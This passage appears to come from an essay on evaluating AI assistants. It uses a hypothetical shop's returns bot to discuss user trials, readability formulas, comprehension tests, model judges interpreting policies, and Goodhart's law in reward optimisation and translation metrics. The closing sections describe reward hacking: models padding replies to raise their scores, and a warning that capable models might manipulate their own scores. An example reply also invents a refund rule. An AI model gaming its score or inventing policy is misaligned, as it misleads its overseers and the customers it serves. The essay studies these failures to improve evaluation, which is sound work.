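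Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the models also answered 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from real people. The shop could be misled in the same way if it tested its assistant on simulated customers.

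The models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The result also depends on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model diagnosed correctly 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students may know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to reject, but the two studies also used different cases.

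### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge how much a model has helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

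The programmers' tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still estimated that it had shortened them by 20 per cent.

The programmers logged their own times, so the measured times were not completely independent of their opinions. But logging the time spent on a task is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken with different tools, since nobody did the same task both ways. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size is uncertain, but a saving of 20 per cent is far outside that range.

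The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten people who had been in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

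A pilot from November avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model and the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The outcome is the script's running time, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The pilot can't show how working with either model compares with working alone.

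How much people say AI helps them also depends on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers could be honest, because AI may speed up work that has little value, such as making a chart that few people need. But seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and METR could inspect public work by two of them. It concluded that both had overstated the gain.

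If people overestimated the benefit of every tool by the same amount, their opinions could still show which tool was better. The shop could compare two versions of its assistant by asking staff which one saved them more time. But this works only if the error is the same for both versions, and people may expect more from the new one.

### What users hear about a model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of such expectations. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first saw a page introducing the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent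 funny acronyms.

Before starting the three tasks, people who had read about a stronger model rated their model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people had actually used, and the description made no significant difference.

People raised their ratings when the model had exceeded their expectations and when they had become more confident working with it. The quality of a person's work did not predict the change in their ratings.

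The experiment gives good evidence that expectations affect ratings, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. It gives weaker evidence that performance doesn't affect ratings. GPT-5 marked the finished work, and its marks correlated with human raters' at only about 0.30, roughly as well as the raters' marks correlated with one another. Marks that noisy could easily hide a real link between performance and ratings. The researchers also analysed changes in ratings, and someone who expects a strong model and gets one has no reason to change their rating.

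Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public rankings such as Chatbot Arena. That goes further than their experiment supports, because every participant saw a name, while Arena hides the models' names until people have voted. The shop can take a precaution like Arena's by asking customers to rate version 2 before telling them it is an upgrade.

### Counting words and syllables

A readability formula isn't affected by expectations, since it uses only counts from the text. Rudolf Flesch's Reading Ease score is one of the best known. As *Senseful Consense* (2026), a study of cookie notices, explains, a higher score means an easier text. A later version, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, so a lower score means an easier text. *Automated Lay Language Summarization of Biomedical Scientific Reviews* (2020) gives the formula:

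grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "You will get a full refund if you send the kettle back by Friday." The sentence has 14 words and 17 syllables.

1. Sentence length contributes 0.39 × 14 = 5.46.
2. Word length contributes 11.8 × 17 ÷ 14 = 14.33.
3. The grade is 5.46 + 14.33 − 15.59 = 4.2, so a ten-year-old should be able to read it.

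Shuffling the words gives "Friday by kettle the refund you if back a send get full will you", which also scores 4.2. So does "You will send a full refund if you get the kettle back by Friday", which has the same words but means that the customer must pay the shop.

The shop could also lower the grade by writing, "You will get a full refund. Send the kettle back by Friday." That version scores 1.5, but the customer may not realise that the refund depends on returning the kettle.

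In ordinary writing, long words and sentences often go with difficult material, so readability formulas can separate some texts by difficulty. *Automated Lay Language Summarization of Biomedical Scientific Reviews* reports a consistent difference between the scores of medical reviews and those of summaries for the public, though even the summaries scored at college level. But the formulas are a poor guide to which summary people will find easier. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability metrics with people's judgements of plain-language summaries. Most correlated poorly with those judgements, including the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the most popular of them. The best language model did better, with a correlation of 0.56, but the judgements were people's opinions of the text, not measures of what they had understood.

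### Testing whether readers understood

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) compared formulas, ratings and comprehension on the same texts. They took 50 scientific abstracts that already had a human-written plain-language summary and had a language model write six more summaries of each. The 150 crowd workers rated summaries for qualities such as simplicity and coherence, then answered multiple-choice questions that were the same for every version.

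Three readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, scored the model's summaries as easier to read than those written by people. Readers rated the two kinds about equally, but they answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. When readers had to recall the content in their own words, the two kinds did not differ significantly.

The equal ratings are weaker evidence than the difference in comprehension. The main comparison included every response, though only about a third passed the researchers' strictest quality checks. Careless responses tend to hide differences, so readers who paid attention might have rated one kind higher.

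Other studies have compared different kinds of text, and their results vary.

| Study | Comparison | Easier by formula | Preferred by readers | Better understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Model's summaries and people's | Model's | About equal | People's |
| *Not too long do read* | Models' very short summaries and researchers' own | Researchers' | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Model-simplified texts and the originals | Not given | Not given | Simplified |
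| Chan and colleagues | Personalised model summaries and experts' | Not given | Personalised | Personalised |

In *Not too long do read* (2025), seven formulas scored the models' summaries as harder to read than the researchers' own, and even harder than the original abstracts. The formulas therefore don't always give models better scores, and the results probably depend on the model, the prompt and the type of summary.

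Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly gave 4,563 people either an original text or a Google model's simplified version. Their results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, because a model's version can be easier than a technical original and still harder than a skilled writer's summary.

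The newest study found a larger benefit from models. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, had 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, the same people asked a chatbot at least three questions before it wrote each of them a personal summary. They understood more with the personal summaries and rated them higher, so ratings and comprehension agreed in this case.

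But the chatbot had already answered their questions before they read the summary, so the study can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the conversation. The expert-written summaries also always came first, so practice could explain some of the gain. Chan and colleagues warn that personalisation can increase the risk of invented claims, and a comprehension test may not catch these. A customer who reads reply C would understand its claim that she has 60 days to return the product, so the shop would have to mark her answers against its real policy, not against the reply.

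### When a cheaper score is good enough

One argument for ratings and metrics is that outcome studies quickly go out of date, whereas a metric can score a new model on the day it comes out. The volunteers in the medical study used their models in autumn 2024, and the journal accepted the paper a year later. Programmers had largely moved on from the tools in the METR trial by the time of the second trial.

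Outcome studies also need many people. Suppose 80 per cent of readers can say what to do next after reading a reply from version 1 of the shop's assistant, and 85 per cent can after reading one from version 2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the shop would need about 900 readers for each version. The result would cover only whether readers can say what to do next. Similarly, a time trial doesn't measure the quality of the work. Some programmers in METR's second trial said their code or its documentation differed depending on whether they had used AI.

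A score that is easier to collect can replace such a study if it has been shown to predict the outcome. The results from Guo and colleagues are a modest example. Although average ratings did not show which kind of summary people understood better, individual readers tended to score higher on the questions for summaries they had rated higher. The figures below show how much a reader's comprehension score rose, on a normalised scale, when the rating or metric was one standard deviation higher.

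| Rating or metric | Rise in comprehension score |
|---|---|
| Readers' rating for faithfulness | 0.048 |
| Readers' rating for simplicity | 0.037 |
| QAEval | 0.039 |
| BLEU | 0.007 |

QAEval is an automated metric that checks whether a summary contains the answers to a set of questions. It predicted comprehension about as well as readers' own ratings for simplicity did, while BLEU was almost useless for predicting it. Of the ten automated metrics, QAEval was the only one with a statistically significant link to comprehension, and it is also the one that most resembles a comprehension test.

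General benchmarks can also predict outcomes if the models differ enough in ability. In the experiment on expectations, where the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, their positions in public rankings predicted the quality of what people produced with them, at least for the messages and acronyms. The medical study used exam questions to make a harder prediction, about which scenarios the users of a particular model would struggle with.

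Even a ranking that picks the best model doesn't show whether that model is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

The shop could test its own scores in a similar way by taking 40 replies with a wide range of clarity marks, having 25 readers answer the three questions about each, and checking whether readers answer more questions correctly when the reply has a higher mark. If they do, assessors' marks would be a reasonable basis for routine comparisons until the assistant or its customers change substantially. Some of the 40 should be polished replies that leave out the return date, since an assessor who already knows the policy is most likely to mark these too generously.

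## Whether conformity with policy intent can be scored

A comprehension test can show that the customer on day 34 understood reply B's promise of a refund, but not whether the shop should have promised one. That depends on how well the reply conforms to the returns policy. Assessors can't score conformity consistently until they know whether to follow the policy's wording or its purpose.

### Vehicles in the park

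Legal theorists have argued about this choice for decades. In 1958 the philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The ban plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought an official could simply apply the rule to a core case, but had to consider the rule's purpose when a case fell in the penumbra.

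Lon Fuller replied the same year that purpose matters in a rule's core cases too. He imagined residents who want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck still runs, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but few people would want the ban to cover it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a delayed train breaks the rule, but a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow doesn't until he falls asleep.

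The refund request resembles Fuller's truck. "Within 30 days of purchase" is precise, and nobody doubts that day 34 is too late. Assessors who disagree about reply B disagree about whether the shop's stated reason for the rule should override its clear wording.

In 1992 Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, compared rules with standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets out in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves much of that for whoever judges the case to decide afterwards. Rules take more work to write because the author has to settle the details in advance, while standards take more work each time someone applies them. A rule therefore makes more sense when the same situation comes up often. The shop's 30-day limit is a rule, and its aim of giving every customer a month with the product is closer to a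 standard.

### Two readers, two winners

When the shop's assessors considered the policy and its purpose together, they scored reply A at 7 for conformity and reply B at 8. Suppose one assessor now follows only the policy's wording and another only its purpose. The marks for usefulness and clarity stay the same, and both score reply C at 2 for conformity because it invents a rule.

| | Reply A (refuses) | Reply B (grants, explains) | Reply C (grants, invents a rule) |
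|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Clarity | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Conformity, literal reader | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity, purposive reader | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Equal-weight average, literal reader | **7.3** | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Equal-weight average, purposive reader | 5.7 | **7.7** | 6.7 |

The winner changes from reply A to reply B, although the two readers agree about usefulness, clarity and every fact of the case. Each reader also ranks reply C, which contains a false 60-day rule, above the honest reply the other prefers. Averaging their marks makes this worse, because if half the panel agrees with each reader, the average conformity marks are 6.5 for A and 6 for B, and B's total of 6.7 only ties with C's.

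The shop can settle this case by telling its assessors which reading to use. That is much harder with a policy that contains dozens of principles.

### Judges with the same long specification

OpenAI publishes a long specification of how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to three model judges and asked them whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1 per cent of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 per cent and o3 with 35.5 per cent.

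Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of responses. Kappa for all three was only 0.42.

The researchers attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the principles, not to oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model outlined other topics. Judge o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, but Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. In another case, a model explained a simplified method for assessing loan applications. Claude accepted the response, while o3 faulted it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

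Claude was stricter in the first case and o3 in the second, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of marks would not make them agree. The result also depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the judges' verdicts. A majority of judges objected to all five models' responses on 9.7 per cent of the requests where OpenAI's models differed most. When Zhang and colleagues treated one judge's objection to a response as enough, the figure was 49.4 per cent.

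The researchers wrote their requests to force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Judges would probably agree more often about everyday requests. The study also had no panel of human judges, so it doesn't show which model interpreted the specification best.

Judges may disagree about how many responses comply but still agree about which model complies more often. *BMMS* (2026) rescored the same responses with two new judges. The original judge scored 35.0 per cent of GPT-4o's responses as breaking a hard constraint in that model's own specification, while the new judges scored 22.5 and 42.5 per cent that way. Yet the new judges ranked all the models in the same order as each other, and their ranking differed from the original judge's on only one pair of nearly equal models.

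The shop could rely on such a ranking only if the judges interpreted its policy the same way. If version 1 mostly writes replies like A and version 2 mostly writes replies like B, a judge who follows the policy's wording and a judge who follows its purpose will rank the two versions in opposite orders.

### The same policy in different words

A judge that follows a policy's meaning should give the same verdict when someone rewords the policy without changing what it requires. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by having judges label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under different wordings of a written policy. The researchers altered the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each new version kept the same obligations, scope and exceptions, among other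 features.

For comparison, the researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The strict version might count any violation, and the lenient one only clear and significant violations. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The two middle columns exclude changes that would have happened anyway, which the researchers estimated by running the identical prompt several times.

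| Judge | Same prompt again | Equivalent rewording (all kinds) | Exceptions moved | Strict policy to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The judges in Weng and colleagues' study clearly respond to what a policy requires. For every judge, switching to the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as equivalent rewording did, and all but one of the 516 changes went in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real changes in a policy and to mere rewording "with comparable strength".

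Rewording still matters when the shop compares two similar versions of its assistant. If someone tidies up the returns policy between tests, a difference of three or four percentage points could come from the editing, so the shop should use identical wording for both versions. A panel of different judges may also help, because the judges tended to change their verdicts on different cases.

Rewording the policy had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large, advanced model tested, beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency. The researchers still rate it "Fragile", partly because 31 per cent of its changed verdicts came in clear cases, from rewordings that kept the policy's meaning. But about half the cases were clear and three of the five kinds of rewording kept the meaning, so about 30 per cent of changes would fall in this group if they were scattered at random.

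### A policy that people read differently

Stable verdicts are of little use if they are wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated conversations between AI agents and airline and retail customers. The agents could change bookings and orders, and each company had a written policy on when they were allowed to. Im and a colleague independently judged 120 of the conversations. One question was whether the agent had complied with the policy.

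They agreed on 65 per cent of the conversations. They then met to clarify the criterion and decided to judge only the final state, so an agent that made a mistake and corrected it would count as compliant. When they judged all 120 again, they agreed on 74 per cent, but kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both now said "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49 to 63 per cent. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, rose from 0.32 to 0.60, so the meeting appears to have helped if agreement is measured by AC1 but not if it is measured by kappa.

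The narrower criterion also changed what the annotators were measuring. If the shop's assistant first refused a customer a refund, then granted it when she protested, the assistant would count as compliant, even though a less persistent customer would not have received the refund.

The two annotators resolved their remaining disagreements together, and Im compared the final labels with four automated evaluators. These included a model judge that read only the conversation and another that also had the policy. The four evaluators' estimated agreement with the human labels on compliance ranged from 59.5 to 67.2 per cent. A rule that answered "compliant" every time would have scored 68.8 per cent. The margins of error are wide, so the evaluators may not be worse than that rule, but none scored higher.

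A more capable judge did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels on compliance 59.9 per cent of the time without the policy, but only 46.0 per cent with it. With the policy, it caught all 11 cases in which an agent had made a forbidden change, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. This may be partly because the annotators forgave mistakes that an agent later corrected, while a judge that checked every step against the policy would count them.

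### Narrow rules

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found almost the reverse: people agreed nearly perfectly and the model judge failed. The study tested a flight-booking assistant against 20 rules. Programs could check 16 of them directly, and a model judge helped to check the other four:

- Mention premium options when they are available.
- Suggest a round trip when a customer asks for a one-way ticket but might plausibly want to return.
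- Get the customer's explicit confirmation before making any change.
- Never reveal internal pricing codes.

Two people labelled 208 cases under these rules and disagreed about one. The judge matched their shared verdict in 39.6 per cent of the remaining cases, with a kappa of 0.08. It reported violations in 77 per cent of cases, while the people found them in 20 per cent. Always answering "no violation" would have matched the people about 80 per cent of the time. In a repeat test, however, the judge gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time.

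Every violation the judge reported under the confirmation rule was a false alarm. The assistant mostly searched for flights and hardly ever booked, held or cancelled anything, so it rarely had anything for the customer to confirm. The judge may have looked for a confirmation without first checking whether the rule applied.

Other model judges have done much better with narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge decided whether each of 90 responses committed one named violation. The judge agreed with the people nearly as closely as the people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.71 against 0.76).

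| Study | What the judges assessed | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | Compliance with a whole policy | 65%, then 74% | 46–68% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | One named violation in each response | 89% | 87% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Four narrow rules | 99.5% | 40% |

These results suggest that people find it harder to agree when a policy is broad, and that a model can still judge poorly when the policy is narrow. *PASTA* (2026) also found limited agreement on a broad task. Three experts scored how seriously documents describing AI models violated various policies, and their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement).

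The studies differ in other ways, so the breadth of the policy may not explain the whole gap. Both annotators in the flight-booking study were among its authors and probably shared an understanding of the rules that outsiders would lack. Im chose conversations partly by how the automated evaluators had disagreed about them, so the sample may have included more difficult cases than usual.

The rewording experiment gives cleaner evidence that a judge can be at fault even when the case isn't ambiguous. For the four smaller judges, equivalent rewording changed 2.7 to 6.5 per cent of verdicts on clear cases, beyond their ordinary inconsistency. The effect was similar for all cases together.

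To find out whether its policy or its judge is the problem, the shop could ask two people who didn't write the policy to mark the same 100 replies. If they often disagree, a better judge won't help until the shop clarifies what it wants. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the shop should change the judge or its prompt.

### Splitting a policy into clauses

Im would address the disagreement over whole policies by turning each clause into a check on particular events and setting aside the parts that need interpretation. Some evidence suggests that judges handle separate clauses well. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), people and a model evaluator judged each specification separately and reached a kappa of 0.86. In *SpecAlign* (2026), two doctoral students and a model judge agreed unanimously on compliance with a specification in 93.7 per cent of cases. But the examples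 in *SpecAlign* were synthetic, with one response chosen for complying and another rejected for violating, so few were probably borderline.

Some policy clauses can be checked without a model. In Im's study, one of the four evaluators was a simple program that checked whether a task called for a change to the company's records and whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, while the cheapest model judge approved all 11 when given a shortened transcript and 10 when given the full one. In one case, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, but the conversation was polite and ended smoothly.

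The program could detect only whether a change had happened, so it missed 25 cases in which the agent was right to make a change but got the details or the timing wrong. Its verdicts on compliance with the policy as a whole matched people's 59.5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the four main evaluators.

Mishra and colleagues also replaced their failed judge with programs. For the confirmation rule, a program looks for changes the customer had not explicitly confirmed. For the other three rules, it compares patterns of words in the assistant's response with the information the assistant had. The researchers acknowledge that these checks may miss violations that depend on meaning. If the shop searched its replies for "60 days", it would catch reply C but not a reply promising "two months".

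### What the clauses leave out

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) divided published guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and had model judges apply them one at a time. They found some statements easy to evaluate this way, such as OpenAI's guideline that refusals should be about a sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching.

Another statement required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. It didn't explain what the advice was for. When models responded to an emergency with CPR instructions, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues object that CPR could prevent the harm the statement is about. The judges read the wording fairly, so much of the fault lies with the statement, as the researchers recognise. A better judge of literal compliance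 would reach the same verdict more reliably.

The shop could try to avoid this by writing its purpose into a new clause. If the 30 days ran from delivery instead of purchase, reply B would also conform to the wording. The table shows how both versions of the clause, and the purpose, apply to four customers who ask for a refund on day 34.

| Customer's situation | 30 days from purchase | 30 days from delivery | A month with the product |
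|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrived eight days late | Refuse | Refund | Refund |
| The parcel arrived the next day | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The parcel arrived the next day, but the shop had the product for ten days to repair it | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| The parcel arrived the next day as a gift, and the recipient opened it on day 20 | Refuse | Refuse | Unclear |

The new clause gives the right answer for late parcels but not for repairs. The shop could add a clause about repairs too, but somebody has to think of each exception first. In the gift case, the purpose is unclear because the shop never decided whether "customer" means the buyer or the person who uses the product. Kaplow's argument about cost suggests when to stop adding clauses. Late parcels are common, so a clause about them will soon be worth the effort of writing it. Staff can decide rare cases individually, as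 long as the assistant passes them on.

More clauses also create more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a judge checks 20 clauses and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each. If these errors are independent, it will report at least one violation in about 64 per cent of faultless replies (1 − 0.95^20). The shop could require stronger evidence for each violation, but the judge would then miss more real ones.

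Clauses can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could serve legitimate research or cause harm. Refusing breaks OpenAI's principle of assuming good intentions, and answering may break its safety principles. A judge that scores each principle separately will find a violation whatever the model does. The shop would need to say which clause takes priority, and that decision usually depends on what the clauses are for.

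### The right decision for the wrong reason

A reply can pass every check on its decision even if the policy's purpose played no part in producing it. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, discuss a similar problem in two cases from their own work, where language models coded qualitative material and summarised policies. They argue that plausible or high-scoring outputs may still depart from the reasoning and interpretation of context that the task requires. They also report that human evaluators may disagree. For these reasons, they recommend evaluating the process as well as the output. Two illustrative cases can't show how often high scores mislead, but they describe a failure that a score for the final text could easily miss.

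For example, the shop's assistant might have granted the refund on day 34 because the customer's email was polite, and its reply could still be identical to reply B. Asking the assistant for its reasons would be a weak check, since a model can write a plausible justification for a decision it made on other grounds.

The shop could instead send the email again with one fact changed. If the parcel had arrived on time, the customer would have had her full month, and the assistant should refuse the refund. If the parcel was still late but the email was rude, the assistant should still grant it. Assessors can mark each decision right or wrong, and the shop can score how well the assistant follows the policy's purpose by the share of pairs in which it gets both decisions right. That score covers only the facts the shop thought to change, and somebody still has to decide the right answers for each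 pair.

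## What happens when a score becomes the target

Suppose the shop has a score that agrees well with its assessors on the replies its assistant writes today. The shop could use the score only to monitor quality. It could also have the assistant write ten replies to each email and send the highest-scoring one, or train the assistant to write replies that score higher. The last two uses change which replies customers receive, and nobody has tested the score on the new replies. Goodhart's law is the adage that measures lose their value once people start aiming for them.

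### Why a good score stops working

Random error is enough to make a selection disappointing. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally from reply to reply, each following a bell curve. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better than average in expectation, because some high scores go to lucky replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

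expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Quality falls when a higher score no longer means a better reply on average. For example, if long replies are usually more complete, a scoring model may learn to reward length. Once the assistant starts padding its replies, length no longer indicates completeness, but the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think failures of this kind, on replies unlike those the scoring model learned from, caused most of the decline in quality they measured.

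They also warn that a capable model might manipulate its score. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, so their measurements may understate the problem for current models.

### Choosing replies and training on the score

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of several replies and leaves the model unchanged. Training a model to score higher usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, and the cycle repeats. Each round starts from the adjusted model, so training can eventually produce replies that the original model would almost never have written.

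*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scoring model that ranks every reply correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The same scoring model can do worse in training than a less accurate one, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If good and bad replies get nearly equal scores, the language model has little to learn from. Agreement with human rankings is therefore not enough to show that a score is suitable for training.

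### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure how true quality changes as a model is optimised for a score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they had a large "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of replies instead. They then trained smaller scoring models on its judgements and used those models' scores as targets.

The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the target score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score followed this formula:

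gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's usual ones. With n replies to choose from, d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The values of α and β depend on the scoring model. The researchers found the formula using up to 1,000 replies per request, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

The table shows the gain for illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

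| Replies to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

With these values, the shop would get most of the benefit from ten replies and have little reason to worry about the decline. A poorer score has a larger β, so its peak comes sooner.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. It moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so that distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. At the same target score, reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first but reached a higher peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early.

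Larger scoring models and more training data gave better results. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model. If that rule held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by only about 40 per cent. The formula fitted the paper's experiments closely, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest scoring model. The shop could therefore collect far more judgements and still be unable to push a score much further.

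Some training methods learn directly from people's choices without a separate scoring model, but they don't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found the same pattern in these methods, which correcting for length did not eliminate.

All these experiments used a model's judgements as the standard of quality. They show how a score can diverge from the judgements it is meant to approximate, but not how often this happens when people judge the outputs.

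### Translation systems and their metrics

Machine translation developers use automated metrics to build systems that people later rate, so human ratings provide evidence of what happens when a metric becomes the target. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call the resulting distortion "metric interference". They had a translation model write 20 candidates for each text and used a metric to pick one. The table gives the results for English-Chinese. BLEURT is a trained metric like COMET, while chrF compares strings of characters with a reference translation.

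| How the system chose its translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| Picked with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| Picked with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Translations picked using each trained metric scored highest on that metric, while their scores on the other two metrics fell. A gain of more than one COMET point would normally suggest that people prefer the new system more than 90 per cent of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high when COMET is also used to pick the translations.

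Testing with a different metric from the one used to select outputs is a common precaution, but it may not help if the two metrics are related. In most language pairs, COMET and BLEURT scores both rose when either metric was used to select translations. The two metrics were trained on similar data, so they can make the same mistakes. Two model judges also favoured translations they had selected, while the translation metrics' scores for those translations fell.

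Using a metric to select training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million using different metrics. Metrics tended to give higher scores to the model trained on data they had been used to select, but most also scored selected data above a random sample. The improvement was probably real, but the scores could not show which metric was best for selecting data.

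The WMT competitions show how targeting a score affects rankings. In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) warned before the human results were in that systems tuned on COMET or MetricX would get artificially high scores. That year, for example, Unbabel's system led on the metrics, although human raters often preferred others.

The gap between automatic and human rankings was clearer in 2025, when Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, while people generally preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may be the cause. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) says its developers rewarded translations that scored well on XCOMET-XXL and with a DeepSeek model judge.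 The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and two other model judges with a similar prompt.

The table shows human scores out of 100 for five language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine system | Place among machine systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2nd |
| English-Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2nd |
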